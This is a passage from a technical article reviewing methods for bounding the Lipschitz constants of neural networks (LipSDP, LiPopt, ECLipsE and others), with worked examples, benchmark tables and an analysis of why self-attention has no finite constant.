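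For any changes that the network can produce, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the output changes by at most $\sqrt\rho$ times the input change. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic function of $\Delta$ and $a$. It is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue:

$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I & -M_1^\top T\\ -TM_1 & 2T-M_2^\top M_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad T=\mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n).$$

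Both $\rho$ and $T$ enter this matrix linearly, so a semidefinite solver can find the smallest $\rho$, and the certified bound is $\sqrt\rho$. On the ramp, $\rho=1$ and $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ give

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&-1\\-1&1&1\\-1&1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

which is the column $(1,-1,-1)$ times its own transpose and therefore has no negative eigenvalue.

Each further hidden layer adds a row and a column of blocks. With three weight matrices, the condition is

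$$\begin{bmatrix}\rho I&-M_1^\top T_1&0\\-T_1M_1&2T_1&-M_2^\top T_2\\0&-T_2M_2&2T_2-M_3^\top M_3\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

The zeros appear because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. Faster methods exploit this pattern.

### Two valid variants and a faulty one

LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for every neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but can only give an equal or higher bound. Fazlyab and colleagues timed both on a nine-core computer.

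| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 5 s | 3 s |
| 1 hidden layer of 3,000 neurons | 735 s | 473 s |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, in pieces | 708 s | 216 s |

LipSDP-Neuron took 141 times as long on a network with six times as many neurons. The deep network has 50,000 neurons, and bounding it was feasible only by splitting it into five-layer pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the results. Multiplying brings back part of the layer product's weakness, because it doesn't account for whether the steepest direction out of one piece matches the steepest direction into the next.

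The original paper also included LipSDP-Network, which adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues called it the most accurate variant, but its bounds aren't valid. For the ramp, it gives an upper bound of 0 on the Lipschitz constant. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) credits the first counterexample to *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020).

In a corrected version of their paper, Fazlyab and colleagues removed LipSDP-Network. An appendix still couples pairs of neurons, but only when one of the two inputs is fixed. This bounds the average slope between that input and any other, which is enough to certify one image but not to bound the Lipschitz constant.

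The error persisted after the correction. In May 2024, the code page of Fazlyab and colleagues still listed the coupled variant as the most accurate. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) speeds up LipSDP by coupling only neurons within a band of width $\tau$. Xu and Sivaranjani accept only the case $\tau=0$, which has no coupling.

### A benchmark that isn't a lower bound

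Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on MNIST networks with five hidden layers and at least 97% accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave lower bounds on the output change's worst case than SeqLip and CPLip did, that is, tighter certificates. (CPLip is a method by Combettes and Pesquet whose cost grows exponentially with the number of layers.) They also concluded that LipSDP almost coincides with the true constant. Their evidence was a comparison with what they call the naive lower bound,

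$$\|M_KM_{K-1}\cdots M_1\|_2 .$$

The naive lower bound is the slope the network would have if every ReLU were on. It is valid only if some input turns them all on, or if the network reaches an equally steep slope in some other way. For $g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$, the naive lower bound is 2 but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. If a network has one hidden layer no wider than the input, then for almost any choice of weights some input turns on every neuron, but this isn't guaranteed with five hidden layers.

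LipSDP can't give a bound below this number, the norm of the multiplied matrices, whatever the true constant is. If every slope is 1, then $a_i=v_i$, every slope condition becomes $0\ge0$, and the multipliers have no effect. The matrix inequality must still hold for such changes, so $\sqrt\rho$ is at least that norm. The close agreement that Fazlyab and colleagues found therefore shows that LipSDP did about as well as its slope conditions allow, but not how far both numbers lie above the true constant.

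LipSDP's bounds can lie far above the true Lipschitz constant on deep random networks. In a wide network with He initialisation, a hidden layer whose ReLUs are all on lengthens a typical vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so going from one hidden layer to ten raises the lowest value LipSDP can return by a factor of about 23. The true constant of an extremely wide network without biases hardly grows with depth, so LipSDP's slack on such networks must grow exponentially with depth, though possibly more slowly than the layer product's.

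*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative upper bound with a polynomial-time guarantee. Even if this is correct, it only compares LipSDP with other upper bounds, and the tightest of these can still be exponentially larger than the true Lipschitz constant.

### The gradient norm as a polynomial

LipSDP works in the Euclidean norm. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, wanted bounds for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Their method, LiPopt, treats the activation slopes as unknowns between 0 and 1. For a network with one output, the dual norm of the gradient is then at most the maximum of

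$$p(t,s_1,\dots,s_{K-1})=t^\top M_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1)\,M_2^\top\cdots\mathrm{diag}(s_{K-1})\,M_K^\top ,$$

where each entry of $t$ lies between $-1$ and 1. This is a polynomial whose degree equals the number of weight matrices. For the ramp it is $t(s_1-s_2)$, which has a maximum of 1. For the disguised identity it is $t(s_1+s_2)$, which has a maximum of 2, so LiPopt makes the same mistake as LipSDP there.

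Maximising such a polynomial is NP-hard in general, but a number $\lambda$ is an upper bound whenever $\lambda-p$ is never negative. LiPopt proves this by writing $\lambda-p$ as a sum of terms that can't be negative. It first substitutes $t=2s_0-1$, so that every variable lies between 0 and 1, and then uses products of factors such as $s_j$ and $1-s_j$ with non-negative weights. For the ramp with $\lambda=1$,

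$$1-p=s_0(1-s_1)+s_0s_2+(1-s_0)s_1+(1-s_0)(1-s_2).$$

Every term on the right is at least zero, so 1 is a certified bound.

Matching the coefficients on both sides gives equations that are linear in the weights and $\lambda$, so a linear program can find the smallest $\lambda$. LiPopt-$k$ allows products of up to $k$ factors. The lowest usable $k$ is the number of weight matrices, and raising $k$ never raises the bound. In the full version, the bounds converge to the maximum of $p$ as $k$ grows. That maximum may still exceed the true constant, because $p$ lets the slopes vary independently. For the disguised identity, no value of $k$ gives a bound below 2.

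The programs grow quickly with $k$. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products for $k=2$ and 930 million for $k=3$. They reduce the number by using only products of variables that the network connects, so LiPopt runs fastest on networks with few connections. On some sparse networks, this means the bounds are no longer guaranteed to converge, but they remain valid.

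They also tested a semidefinite alternative, Shor's relaxation. It replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. If the new variables equal those products, the matrix has rank one and no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation drops the rank condition, which makes the problem tractable but may raise its maximum.

### A gap of five per cent

To judge these bounds, Latorre and colleagues computed the gradient at 50,000 random points around zero and took the largest norm as the sampled slope. They report each bound's error relative to this slope, so an error of 0.2 means a gap ratio of 1.2.

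The first experiments used random networks with one or two hidden layers, with ten networks for each combination of width and sparsity. LiPopt's bound at its lowest degree was competitive with the semidefinite relaxation's, especially with two hidden layers. At the next degree, it was tighter in every setting. The layer product was too large to fit on the plots, as was LipSDP's bound for the networks with one hidden layer. Some of LipSDP's excess may come from converting its Euclidean bound to $\ell_\infty$.

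The most informative test used an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Latorre and colleagues removed 95% of its weights, retrained the rest without losing test accuracy, and bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8.

| Method | Value | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest of 50,000 sampled slopes | 84.2 | |
| LiPopt-4 | 88.3 | 1.05 |
| LiPopt-3 | 94.6 | 1.12 |
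| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 | 1.17 |
| Layer product | 691.5 | 8.21 |

The true Lipschitz constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3. The layer product is therefore about eight times too high, while random sampling underestimates the constant by at most 5%. Almost all of the gap between these two bounds comes from the layer product's overestimate.

Random sampling may not do this well on other networks, since this one has only a twentieth of its original connections. Latorre and colleagues left LipSDP out of the comparison because converting its bound to $\ell_\infty$ would have multiplied it by 28, so the experiment doesn't test LipSDP's accuracy in its own norm.

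### Tying the slopes to the inputs

LiPopt ignores the biases and lets a ReLU be on at inputs where it is off. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, add the missing link. If $z$ is the input to a ReLU and $u$ is its slope, they require

$$u(u-1)=0,\qquad (u-\tfrac12)\,z\ge0 .$$

The equation forces $u$ to be 0 or 1. The inequality forces it to be 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. At $z=0$, $u$ can be either.

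The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose true Lipschitz constant is 1, illustrates the difference. A slope of 2 would require both ReLUs to be on, but one needs $x>0.01$ and the other needs $x<0$. Chen and colleagues' conditions rule this out, while LiPopt's polynomial still reaches 2. For the disguised identity, Chen and colleagues' conditions still allow a slope of 2 at $x=0$, as LipMIP's do.

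Solving the full problem exactly would be as hard as computing the constant, so Chen and colleagues relax it in two ways. SHOR applies Shor's relaxation to the new conditions. HR-2 also introduces variables for products of up to four factors, but only within small groups, such as one neuron's input and its slope. It uses the simpler relaxation for the equations that connect whole layers. They call HR-2 heuristic because of this choice, but it still gives a valid upper bound.

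They compared the methods on random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, again in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and with 50,000 random points for the lower bound. These are the results for one network at each level of sparsity, where a larger number means more connections:

| Sparsity level | Steepest sampled slope | HR-2 | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
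| 40 | 1.56 | 2.05 | 2.86 | out of memory |
| 60 | 1.65 | 2.41 | 3.85 | out of memory |
| 80 | 1.86 | 2.68 | 4.68 | out of memory |

HR-2's gap ratio stays between 1.3 and 1.5, while LiPopt-3's rises from 1.5 to 2.5 as the network gets denser. On the densest network, LiPopt-3's bound is at least 1.7 times the true Lipschitz constant, because HR-2's valid upper bound is lower by that factor. HR-2 was also faster on that network, taking 10 seconds compared with 71 for LiPopt-3.

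A second hidden layer widened the gap. For networks with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, Chen and colleagues used HR-1, a relaxation that takes less computation. Its gap ratio was 2.5 on the sparsest network and 3.3 on the densest. Results from LiPopt-4 show that a good part of this gap is slack in HR-1's bounds. On the two sparsest networks, LiPopt-4 gave bounds of 0.29 and 0.85, while HR-1 gave 0.50 and 1.16, so HR-1's bounds were at least 1.7 and 1.4 times too high. LiPopt-4 needed almost eight hours for the second of these networks and ran out of memory on the denser ones.

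Semidefinite bounds work well for networks with one hidden layer. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the quantity to maximise is bilinear in two sets of sign variables, so by Grothendieck's inequality the relaxation is less than 1.79 times the true maximum. If the hidden layer is no wider than the input, then for almost any weights every on-off pattern occurs at some input, and this maximum is the true Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The argument doesn't extend to deeper networks.

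### An MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons

Chen and colleagues also bounded the Lipschitz constant of a trained network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons. For numerical reasons, they restricted the inputs to a box in which every pixel lies between $-10$ and 10, a much wider range than real images use.

| Method | Value for one output | Gap ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest of 50,000 sampled slopes | 9.69 | | |
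| HR-2 | 14.56 | 1.50 | 3.4 hours |
| SHOR | 17.85 | 1.84 | 48 minutes |
| LiPopt-3 | out of memory | | |

HR-2 proves that SHOR is at least 1.2 times the true constant, but it is unknown how much of the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the upper bound being too high and how much from the lower bound being too low. The lower bound is probably easier to improve. Random sampling sets which of the 500 neurons are on without using the slope, whereas a search over on-off patterns could turn on only the neurons that make the output rise faster in a given direction. Every pattern should occur at some input here, though perhaps outside the box, so the search would give an attainable lower bound on the constant over all inputs.

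Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained this network in 2018 with a semidefinite bound in the training objective, which favored weights that keep such bounds small. The gap of 1.5 on this network may therefore be smaller than on ordinary ones.

Moderate differences between bounds can greatly affect certification. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons to separate points near a sphere of radius 1 from those near a sphere of radius 2. They tried to certify a million random points with a single Lipschitz bound for the whole region.

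| Change allowed in every coordinate | Certified with HR-2 | Certified with LiPopt-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88% | 69% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 37% | 0% |

Both columns concern the same classifier, so the difference comes entirely from the bounds. On the MNIST network, HR-2 certified 68% of test images against changes of 0.1 per pixel, compared with 65% for the earlier method of Raghunathan and co-authors.

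### Splitting the semidefinite program by layer

None of these programs can handle a whole network that is both deep and wide. Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that LipSDP's running time grows as $n^4m^4$ for $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, so doubling the depth makes it 16 times slower. Their method, ECLipsE, reduces this growth to $nm^4$.

It relies on the zeros in LipSDP's matrix. Instead of checking the whole matrix for negative eigenvalues, ECLipsE eliminates one layer at a time. It starts with $P_0=I$ and computes

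$$P_i=T_i-\tfrac14\,T_iM_iP_{i-1}^{-1}M_i^\top T_i .$$

If every $P_i$ is positive definite, the certified bound is

$$\sqrt{\big\|M_KP_{K-1}^{-1}M_K^\top\big\|_2}\;.$$

For fixed multipliers, ECLipsE's condition is exactly equivalent to LipSDP's large matrix inequality. ECLipsE loses accuracy only because it chooses each multiplier $T_i$ by solving a small semidefinite program that accounts for only one layer ahead, whereas LipSDP chooses all the multipliers together. With a single hidden layer, there is only one $T_i$, so ECLipsE loses no accuracy relative to LipSDP.

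ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier and computes it with a formula,

$$\lambda_i=\frac{2}{\big\|M_iP_{i-1}^{-1}M_i^\top\big\|_2},$$

which needs no semidefinite solver and reduces the cost to $nm^3$. On the ramp, ECLipsE gives the exact bound of 1. ECLipsE-Fast gives $\sqrt2$, because its formula ignores the output weights $(1,-1)$ when it picks the multiplier.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested 40 random networks, with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer, and allowed 15 minutes for each computation. With 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while both versions of ECLipsE finished at every depth. Where the LipSDP variants finished, ECLipsE's bounds were very close to LipSDP-Neuron's, and ECLipsE-Fast's were very close to LipSDP-Layer's. CPLip gave the tightest bounds on small networks but returned none beyond 20 layers.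 LipDiff, which replaces the semidefinite solver with a first-order method, returned bounds 10 to 100 times larger than the layer product on moderately deep networks, and up to a million times larger on some with 50 layers.

ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. On networks with 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300 neurons per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at 1,000. The total number of neurons also limits semidefinite methods for control systems that contain a neural network. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar decomposition to obtain stability conditions whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers.

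LipLT, which Fazlyab published with Entesari, Roy and Chellappa in 2023, is cheaper still. It writes an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 as half its input plus a remainder whose slopes lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. For one hidden layer, this gives

$$L(f)\le\tfrac12\|M_2M_1\|_2+\tfrac12\|M_2\|_2\|M_1\|_2 .$$

The bound is exact for the ramp, where $M_2M_1=0$, and gives 2 for the disguised identity. With one hidden layer, it is at least half the layer product.

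### Tighter than the layer product, but how close to the truth?

Xu and Sivaranjani judge tightness by dividing each bound by the layer product. This quotient falls as their random networks get deeper, which they take as a sign that their algorithms suit very deep networks. But the layer product also gets looser with depth. Suppose it grows from 100 to 10,000 times the true constant while another bound grows from 50 to 1,000 times the true constant. The quotient then falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the other bound has become 20 times looser. Without a slope found by search, a reader can't tell this case from one in which the bound approaches the true constant.

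Xu and Sivaranjani's MNIST networks have the same problem. All the methods gave similar bounds on networks with three layers of weights, but agreement between methods that use the same slope conditions is weak evidence of accuracy. For example, a certified bound of 20 proves that a layer product of 30 is at least 1.5 times too high, but the true constant could be 19 or 5. A pair search or the slopes at the training images would have narrowed the range with little computation.

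ECLipsE-Fast can reduce the layer product by at most a factor of $\sqrt2$ for each layer of ReLUs. With the multiplier it uses, every eigenvalue of $P_i^{-1}$ is at least half the largest value that the layer product would allow, and the bound scales with the square root of these eigenvalues. In a wide network with He initialisation, each extra layer multiplies the layer product by about 2.83, and therefore ECLipsE-Fast's bound by at least about 2 on average. Over 50 layers, the bound grows by a factor of at least about $10^{15}$, while the true constant of a sufficiently wide network without biases barely changes.

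## How the gap grows with depth, width and ordinary training

Most trained image classifiers are too large for semidefinite programs, so their certified upper bound is the layer product or a modest refinement of it. The lower bound is the steepest slope found by search. For networks trained without any attempt to control the Lipschitz constant, the upper bound is from about 4 to about $10^{40}$ times the lower bound.

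### Depth

Scaman and Virmaux trained convolutional networks of four depths on MNIST. The deeper networks repeat one middle layer, a 64-to-64-channel convolution, so the depths are fairly comparable. The gap ratios below use the slope found by simulated annealing, which at every depth is steeper than the steepest slope found at a data point.

| Layers | Layer product | SeqLip | Steepest data point | Simulated annealing | Gap ratio, layer product | Gap ratio, SeqLip |
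|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 12.6 | 25.5 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 16.8 | 22.2 | 36 | 15 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 31.2 | 43.6 | 278 | 83 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 38.3 | 107.8 | 42,000 | 7,600 |

Between four and ten layers, each extra layer multiplies the layer product by about 5.4 on average and the found slope by about 1.3, so the gap ratio grows by a factor of about 4.3 per layer.

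SeqLip lowers the bound by a factor of 2 at four layers and 5.4 at ten. These values come from the gradient-ascent version of SeqLip, so they aren't certified bounds. For large layers, Scaman and Virmaux also kept only the 200 largest singular values, which can only lower the result.

At ten layers, the steepest slope found by annealing was 2.8 times as steep as any at a data point. Searching the data points alone would have given a gap ratio of about 118,000. Scaman and Virmaux think the annealing values are probably still too low, because a grid search found steeper slopes than annealing did on their two-input networks. But even if the ten-layer network had a slope a hundred times as steep as the one annealing found, its layer product would still be about 400 times too high.

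The limited precision of pixel values is another reason to attribute the gap to the upper bound. An MNIST pixel takes 256 values, so on a scale from 0 to 1, two different images are at least 1/255 apart. Suppose the network's outputs for any two images differ by at most 1,000. Then the average slope between two images is at most 255,000, and the layer product of 4.5 million is more than 17 times that. The network might still be steeper between the images, at pixel values that an 8-bit file can't store.

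AlexNet has eight layers with weights, and its layer product is 36.2 million, an average factor of 8.8 per layer. SeqLip lowers the bound to about 5.45 million. Scaman and Virmaux report no lower bound for AlexNet, so their results give no gap ratio. They call the layer product "probably well above the true Lipschitz constant", but in their conclusion they leave open whether such bounds are close to the true value.

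The gap doesn't always grow this fast with depth. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D and fitted power laws to the results. According to these fits, going from two hidden layers to five multiplies the layer product by 21 and the found slope by 6.4, so the gap ratio grows by a factor of 3.3, or 1.5 per added layer.

In the same networks before training, going from two hidden layers to five raises the layer product by a factor of only 1.3 and reduces the found slope by a factor of ten. The gap ratio grows by a factor of 2.4 per layer, not far from the 2.83 expected for wide random networks. Training therefore made the gap less sensitive to depth in these networks, probably because it aligns the directions in which successive layers stretch, which are aligned only by chance when the weights are random.

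### Training and width

Khromov and Singh followed both bounds through training for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, again on MNIST1D.

| Hidden neurons | Growth of found slope | Growth of layer product | Change in gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times | 1.05 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times | 0.25 times |

The difference between the two bounds grows, but their ratio hardly changes at width 256 and falls by a factor of four at width 65,536. The bounds have been described as drifting apart rapidly, but this does not hold for their ratio.

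Random-matrix estimates suggest that, with PyTorch's default initial weights, the layer product should start near 1.4 at width 256 and near 14 at width 65,536. The slope at a typical input should start near 0.35 at both widths, which is close to the 0.37 that Khromov and Singh measured at width 256. On these estimates, the gap ratio stays near 4 in the narrower network and falls from about 40 to about 10 in the wider one.

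The wide network starts with a large gap because, while the weights are random, extra width raises the product of the layer norms without making the function much steeper. Training then aligns the two layers, so the slope grows faster than the norms. The fortyfold growth shows that even this network is far from lazy training.

Late in training, Khromov and Singh find that both bounds grow roughly as a power of the number of epochs, or passes through the data. These are the fitted exponents:

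| Network and data | Layer product | Found slope | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST1D, cross-entropy loss | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Fully connected, MNIST1D, squared error | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 7.32 | 0.49 | 6.83 |

The gap ratio changes slowly in the first three rows. In the cross-entropy run, it rises by a factor of about 1.6 between epochs 2,500 and 83,000. For ResNet50, it rises by a factor of about 16 between epochs 60 and 90, almost entirely because the layer product grows.

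Khromov and Singh also give a theoretical argument that the Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to the number of training steps. Their derivation bounds the distance between the outputs for any two inputs, then divides by $r$, the largest distance between two inputs. This bounds the average slope only between inputs a distance $r$ apart. Inputs a thousandth as far apart could have a slope a thousand times steeper without violating the bound on outputs, so the derivation doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant.

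More data also widened the gap somewhat. According to the fits, going from 100 to 4,000 training examples multiplies the layer product by about 7 and the found slope by about 4.

Width has a less regular effect. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks on the 50,000 small training photographs of CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20. They varied the width of the first layer from 5 to 60 channels, widening later layers in proportion. Both the layer product and the found slope rose with width, peaked near 11 or 12 channels, and then fell. At the peak, the network has about as many parameters as there are training images. The test loss rose and fell in the same way, a pattern known as double descent.

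A common explanation is that a network with barely enough parameters to fit every image has few ways to do so and ends up with a jagged function, while a larger network can fit them with a smoother one. On CIFAR-10, the found slopes rise from 148 with 5 channels to 756 with 10, then fall to 172 with 20 and 106 with 40. The layer product follows the same pattern, so much of the change with width here is in the steepness of the function rather than the looseness of the bound.

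At extreme widths, the bounds can diverge from each other. In the fully connected networks on MNIST1D, the layer product starts to rise again after falling. Khromov and Singh suggest a link to a possible third phase of the test loss. But the spectral norm of a random matrix grows as rows are added, which would produce the same rise without any change in the function.

### Forty orders of magnitude

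Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet three times and computed slopes at 200,000 training images. The layer product was already about $10^{27}$ before training. During training, the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

A factor of $10^{40}$ over 50 layers works out to 6.3 per layer, only somewhat more than the 4.3 per layer in the MNIST networks.

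Some of the excess comes from how the bound is computed. In ResNet50, batch normalisation follows each convolution and multiplies every channel by its own factor. Khromov and Singh multiply the convolution's norm by the largest of these factors. Suppose a layer scales one channel by 0.01 and another by 1, and batch normalisation then scales the first by 100 and the second by 1. Together they leave both channels unchanged, but the product of their norms is 100. Merging the two steps into one matrix before taking the norm would give a valid bound of 1.

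Skip connections also add slack. ResNet50 is built from blocks that compute $x+g(x)$, and if $g$ has a Lipschitz bound of $C$, the block's bound is $C+1$. This bound can be tight when $g(x)$ changes in the same direction as $x$. But if $g(x)=-x/2$, the block halves its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0.5, while its bound is 1.5.

The argument from pixel values is much stronger here than for MNIST. Even if the outputs for two photographs could differ by a million, the average slope between two different 8-bit images would be less than 300 million. At least 30 of the 40 orders of magnitude would then be slack for any pair of such images. Whether the remaining orders are also slack depends on how steep ResNet50 is away from the training images, which a search over those images can't determine.

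The lower bound takes more compute than the upper bound, so Khromov and Singh calculated it on a sample of the images. They estimate that using all the images would take almost as much compute as training. A single checkpoint would require about 1.2 million Jacobians, while the 90-epoch training run takes about 106,000 gradient evaluations on batches of 1,024 images.

An iterative method can find a Jacobian's norm without writing out the matrix. It repeatedly passes a vector forwards and then backwards through the network's derivatives until the vector converges to the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. One round for every image takes roughly as much computation as one epoch of training, so 90 rounds per image would take about as much as the entire 90-epoch training run. The layer product can be computed from the weights alone.

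### Slopes between test images

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) used a search that needs less compute, on smaller classifiers, by measuring the slope between pairs of test images. For a fully connected MNIST network, the layer product was 2,042, a tighter semidefinite bound was 801, and the steepest slope was 18.9, giving gap ratios of 108 and 42. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the layer product was 733 and the steepest slope was 2.25, a ratio of 326.

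Measuring slopes between fixed pairs of images is a weak way to search for a network's steepest slope. Bose treats these slopes as the actual Lipschitz constant and concludes that even tight upper bounds are 20 to 50 times too high. Leino and colleagues, who used ascent to find pairs with steeper slopes, reached a lower bound of about 140 on another ordinary MNIST network.

Bose's own results show how much the search matters. A second experiment compares all pairs within sets of images of different sizes:

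| Data | Layer product | Semidefinite bound | Average steepest pair, sets of 50 | Average steepest pair, largest sets | Steepest pair overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 998 | 407 | 15.2 | 27.6 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 727 | not computed | 7.1 | 17.9 | 19.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the layer product is nearly the same as before, but the gap ratio is 38 instead of 326, mostly because the found slope is larger.

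The average over sets approaches the overall maximum as the sets grow, which Bose interprets as convergence to the Lipschitz constant. But the averages would converge in any case, since the largest MNIST sets each contain 5,000 of the 10,000 test images, leaving only two sets to average. The averages approach the slope between the steepest pair of test images, which may be far below the network's steepest slope.

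The slack these experiments establish is much smaller than the gap ratios. If Bose used a valid variant of LipSDP, the semidefinite bounds show that the MNIST layer products are at least 2.5 times too high. It is unknown how much of the remaining factors of 42 and 15 comes from the upper bound being too high and how much from the search finding too low a lower bound.

### Why attention has no finite constant

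For a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, there is no finite upper bound over all inputs, however good the method. The obstacle is self-attention. It takes a sequence of vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of all of them:

$$f_i=V\sum_{j=1}^nP_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_j)}{\sum_k\exp(x_i^\top A^\top x_k)} .$$

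The matrices $A$ and $V$ are learned. The exponential formula, called softmax, turns the scores $x_i^\top A^\top x_j$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm. Their argument is easy to follow with tokens that are single numbers. Take three tokens, 0, $s$ and $-s$, and set $A=V=1$. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3, and its output is 0. Differentiating that output with respect to the first token gives

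$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1}=\frac13+\frac{2s^2}{3},$$

where the second term is the variance of the three tokens. The slope is 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. When the other tokens are far apart, a tiny push on the first token switches almost all its weight to one of them. Since $s$ can be as large as we like, so can the slope. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases doesn't help.

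A gap ratio over all inputs is therefore meaningless for dot-product attention. Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for their vision transformer, based on the slopes they found. Two recent surveys, one by Luo and colleagues and the other titled *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), list only bounds that hold within limited regions of the input space for this kind of attention.

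### Attention on tokens of limited size

Normalisation layers keep a transformer's tokens from growing without limit before they reach attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no token is longer than $R$, the Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2R^4(4n+1)+n}\,.$$

For fixed $R$, the upper bound grows like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The paper also proves a lower bound for $V=I$ that is close to $\sqrt{n-1}$ under realistic conditions. It calls the upper bound tight, which is true of the growth with $n$, but the two bounds can still differ by a large factor. With $A=aI$, $aR^2=100$ and 100 tokens, the upper bound is about 3,470 and the lower bound about 10, a ratio of roughly 350.

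Most of that ratio comes from a weak lower bound. With $R=1$ and $a=100$, a better bound comes from placing 99 tokens at $(0.707,\,0)$ and one at $(0.772,\,0.636)$. Each of the 99 tokens then gives half its weight to the odd token and half to the 99 identical tokens, including itself. Moving the odd token slightly to the right changes this split for all 99 tokens at once. Each of their outputs moves about 11.4 times as far as the odd token, so together they move $11.4\times\sqrt{99}\approx113$ times as far. This raises the lower bound to about 113 and reduces the gap ratio from 350 to about 31.

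Castin and colleagues also measured slopes in real attention layers, using two language models with 12 attention layers each, BERT and GPT-2. They fed the models passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The slope grew at a rate close to $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. On hand-built inputs, with one token at one point and all the others at another, it grew like $\sqrt n$. For BERT, the hand-built tokens were about as large as the real ones, so the difference in growth came from the tokens' arrangement rather than their size.

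Gradient ascent on the slope gave poor results, so the inputs were constructed by hand. The trained version of GPT-2 didn't fit the pattern. Its slope could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer texts produced longer token vectors.

Softmax adds little to the gap. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm. On attention scores from PIQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, measured slopes reached 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3. The slope reaches 1/2 when two tokens each get half the attention weight, and real text comes very close to this case. If a transformer's bound is loose, the looseness must come mainly from how its parts are combined.

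### A transformer with a bound of $10^{264}$

Changing the architecture can make the Lipschitz constant finite. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation layers from a 145-million-parameter language model, scaled down the attention scores and capped the norm of every weight matrix. They also replaced each skip connection $x+g(x)$ with a weighted average of $x$ and $g(x)$, so that if $g$ has a Lipschitz bound of 1, the whole block does too.

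With the norm cap set at 16, the model predicted 39.5% of next tokens correctly, matching the ordinary transformer it was based on, but its certified bound was $10^{264}$. LipsFormer, an earlier design trained in the same study without caps on the weights, had an accuracy of 30.1% and a bound of $10^{130}$.

To calculate their Lipschitz bound, Newhouse and colleagues first bound how large the tokens can become at each layer by combining the weight norms of all earlier layers. They then use this to bound the slope of attention, which increases with token size. Any overestimate of token size therefore inflates the slope bound, and the overestimates compound further as the slope bounds accumulate from layer to layer.

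They don't report a found slope, so the gap ratio can't be calculated for this network. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any token was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. They take this as a sign that the bound may be loose. But small entries don't rule out steep slopes, since a function can rise steeply over a very short distance.

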